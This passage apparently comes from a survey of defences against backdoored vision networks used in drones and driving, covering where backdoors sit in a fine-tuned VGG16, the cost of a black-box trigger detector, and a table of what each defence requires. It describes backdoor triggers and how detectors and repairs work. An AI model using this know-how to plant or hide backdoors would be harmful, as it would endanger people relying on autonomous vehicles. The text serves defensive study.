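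Mynuddin and colleagues include a defence in their work on drones, but Ahmari and colleagues think it needs further adaptation before aircraft with little computing power can use it in real time. Ahmari and colleagues give no error or success rates from before or after the defence, so readers can't compare it with the gaze results.

Ahmari and colleagues did not test a defence of their own. They describe their evaluation framework as a way to identify backdoored networks, but it compares accuracy on images with and without the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it.

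The way the landing-pad network was trained suggests a repair that needs little retraining. It started from a public VGG16 network with new layers added. Only the new layers were trained at first, and later the last four layers of VGG16 were unfrozen too. If the public network was clean, the backdoor must be stored in those four layers or the new ones. A defender with clean landing-pad images could restore the four layers from the public copy, replace the new ones and train them again. This wouldn't work for a network like DAVE-2 or DroNet, where every layer was trained on the driving data.

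### What the defender must have

Some defenders can see only a network's outputs, for instance when a manufacturer keeps the weights secret. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for this situation that needs at most 30 clean images. It pastes part of an incoming image into the clean images, and parts of the clean images into the incoming one. If the pasted part of the incoming image contains a patch trigger, the network tends to give the clean images the attacker's label. For triggers spread over the whole image, the detector adds noise and checks how this affects the label.

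Fu and colleagues built the detector for classifiers. For steering, "the same label" would have to become "within a tolerance", and two clean images of straight roads would then agree without any trigger. The detector is also slow. With 30 clean images, 16 region sizes and 16 noise levels, it needs

$$(16+16+16)\times 30 = 1{,}440$$

extra runs of the network for every frame, or 28,800 per second at DroNet's 20 frames per second. It could check stored recordings, but hardly a drone in flight.

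| Defence | What the defender needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing recorded trajectories | Training data, before training | Simulated driving agents without cameras |
| Limiting each sample's influence | Control of training | Simulated driving agents without cameras |
| DRMGuard detection | Weights and clean images | Gaze and head pose |
| DRMGuard repair | Weights and clean images with correct labels | Gaze |
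| Fine-tuning on clean data | Weights and clean images with correct labels | Gaze |
| Fine-pruning | Weights and clean images with correct labels | Gaze, lane detection |
| Median filtering | Incoming or training images | Lane detection |
| Pasting and noise tests | Outputs and up to 30 clean images | Image classifiers |

A company that trains its own network on purchased data can use any of these defences if it has some clean images, but a company that buys a finished network can't use the first two.

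Nobody appears to have compared fine-tuning, pruning or input filtering across several driving architectures. The study with detailed pruning results reports them only for SCNN, although it also attacked three other lane detectors. Costales and colleagues retrained their steering network on clean data as a control rather than to remove a backdoor. No backdoor detector from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been tested on a camera-based network with a continuous steering output.
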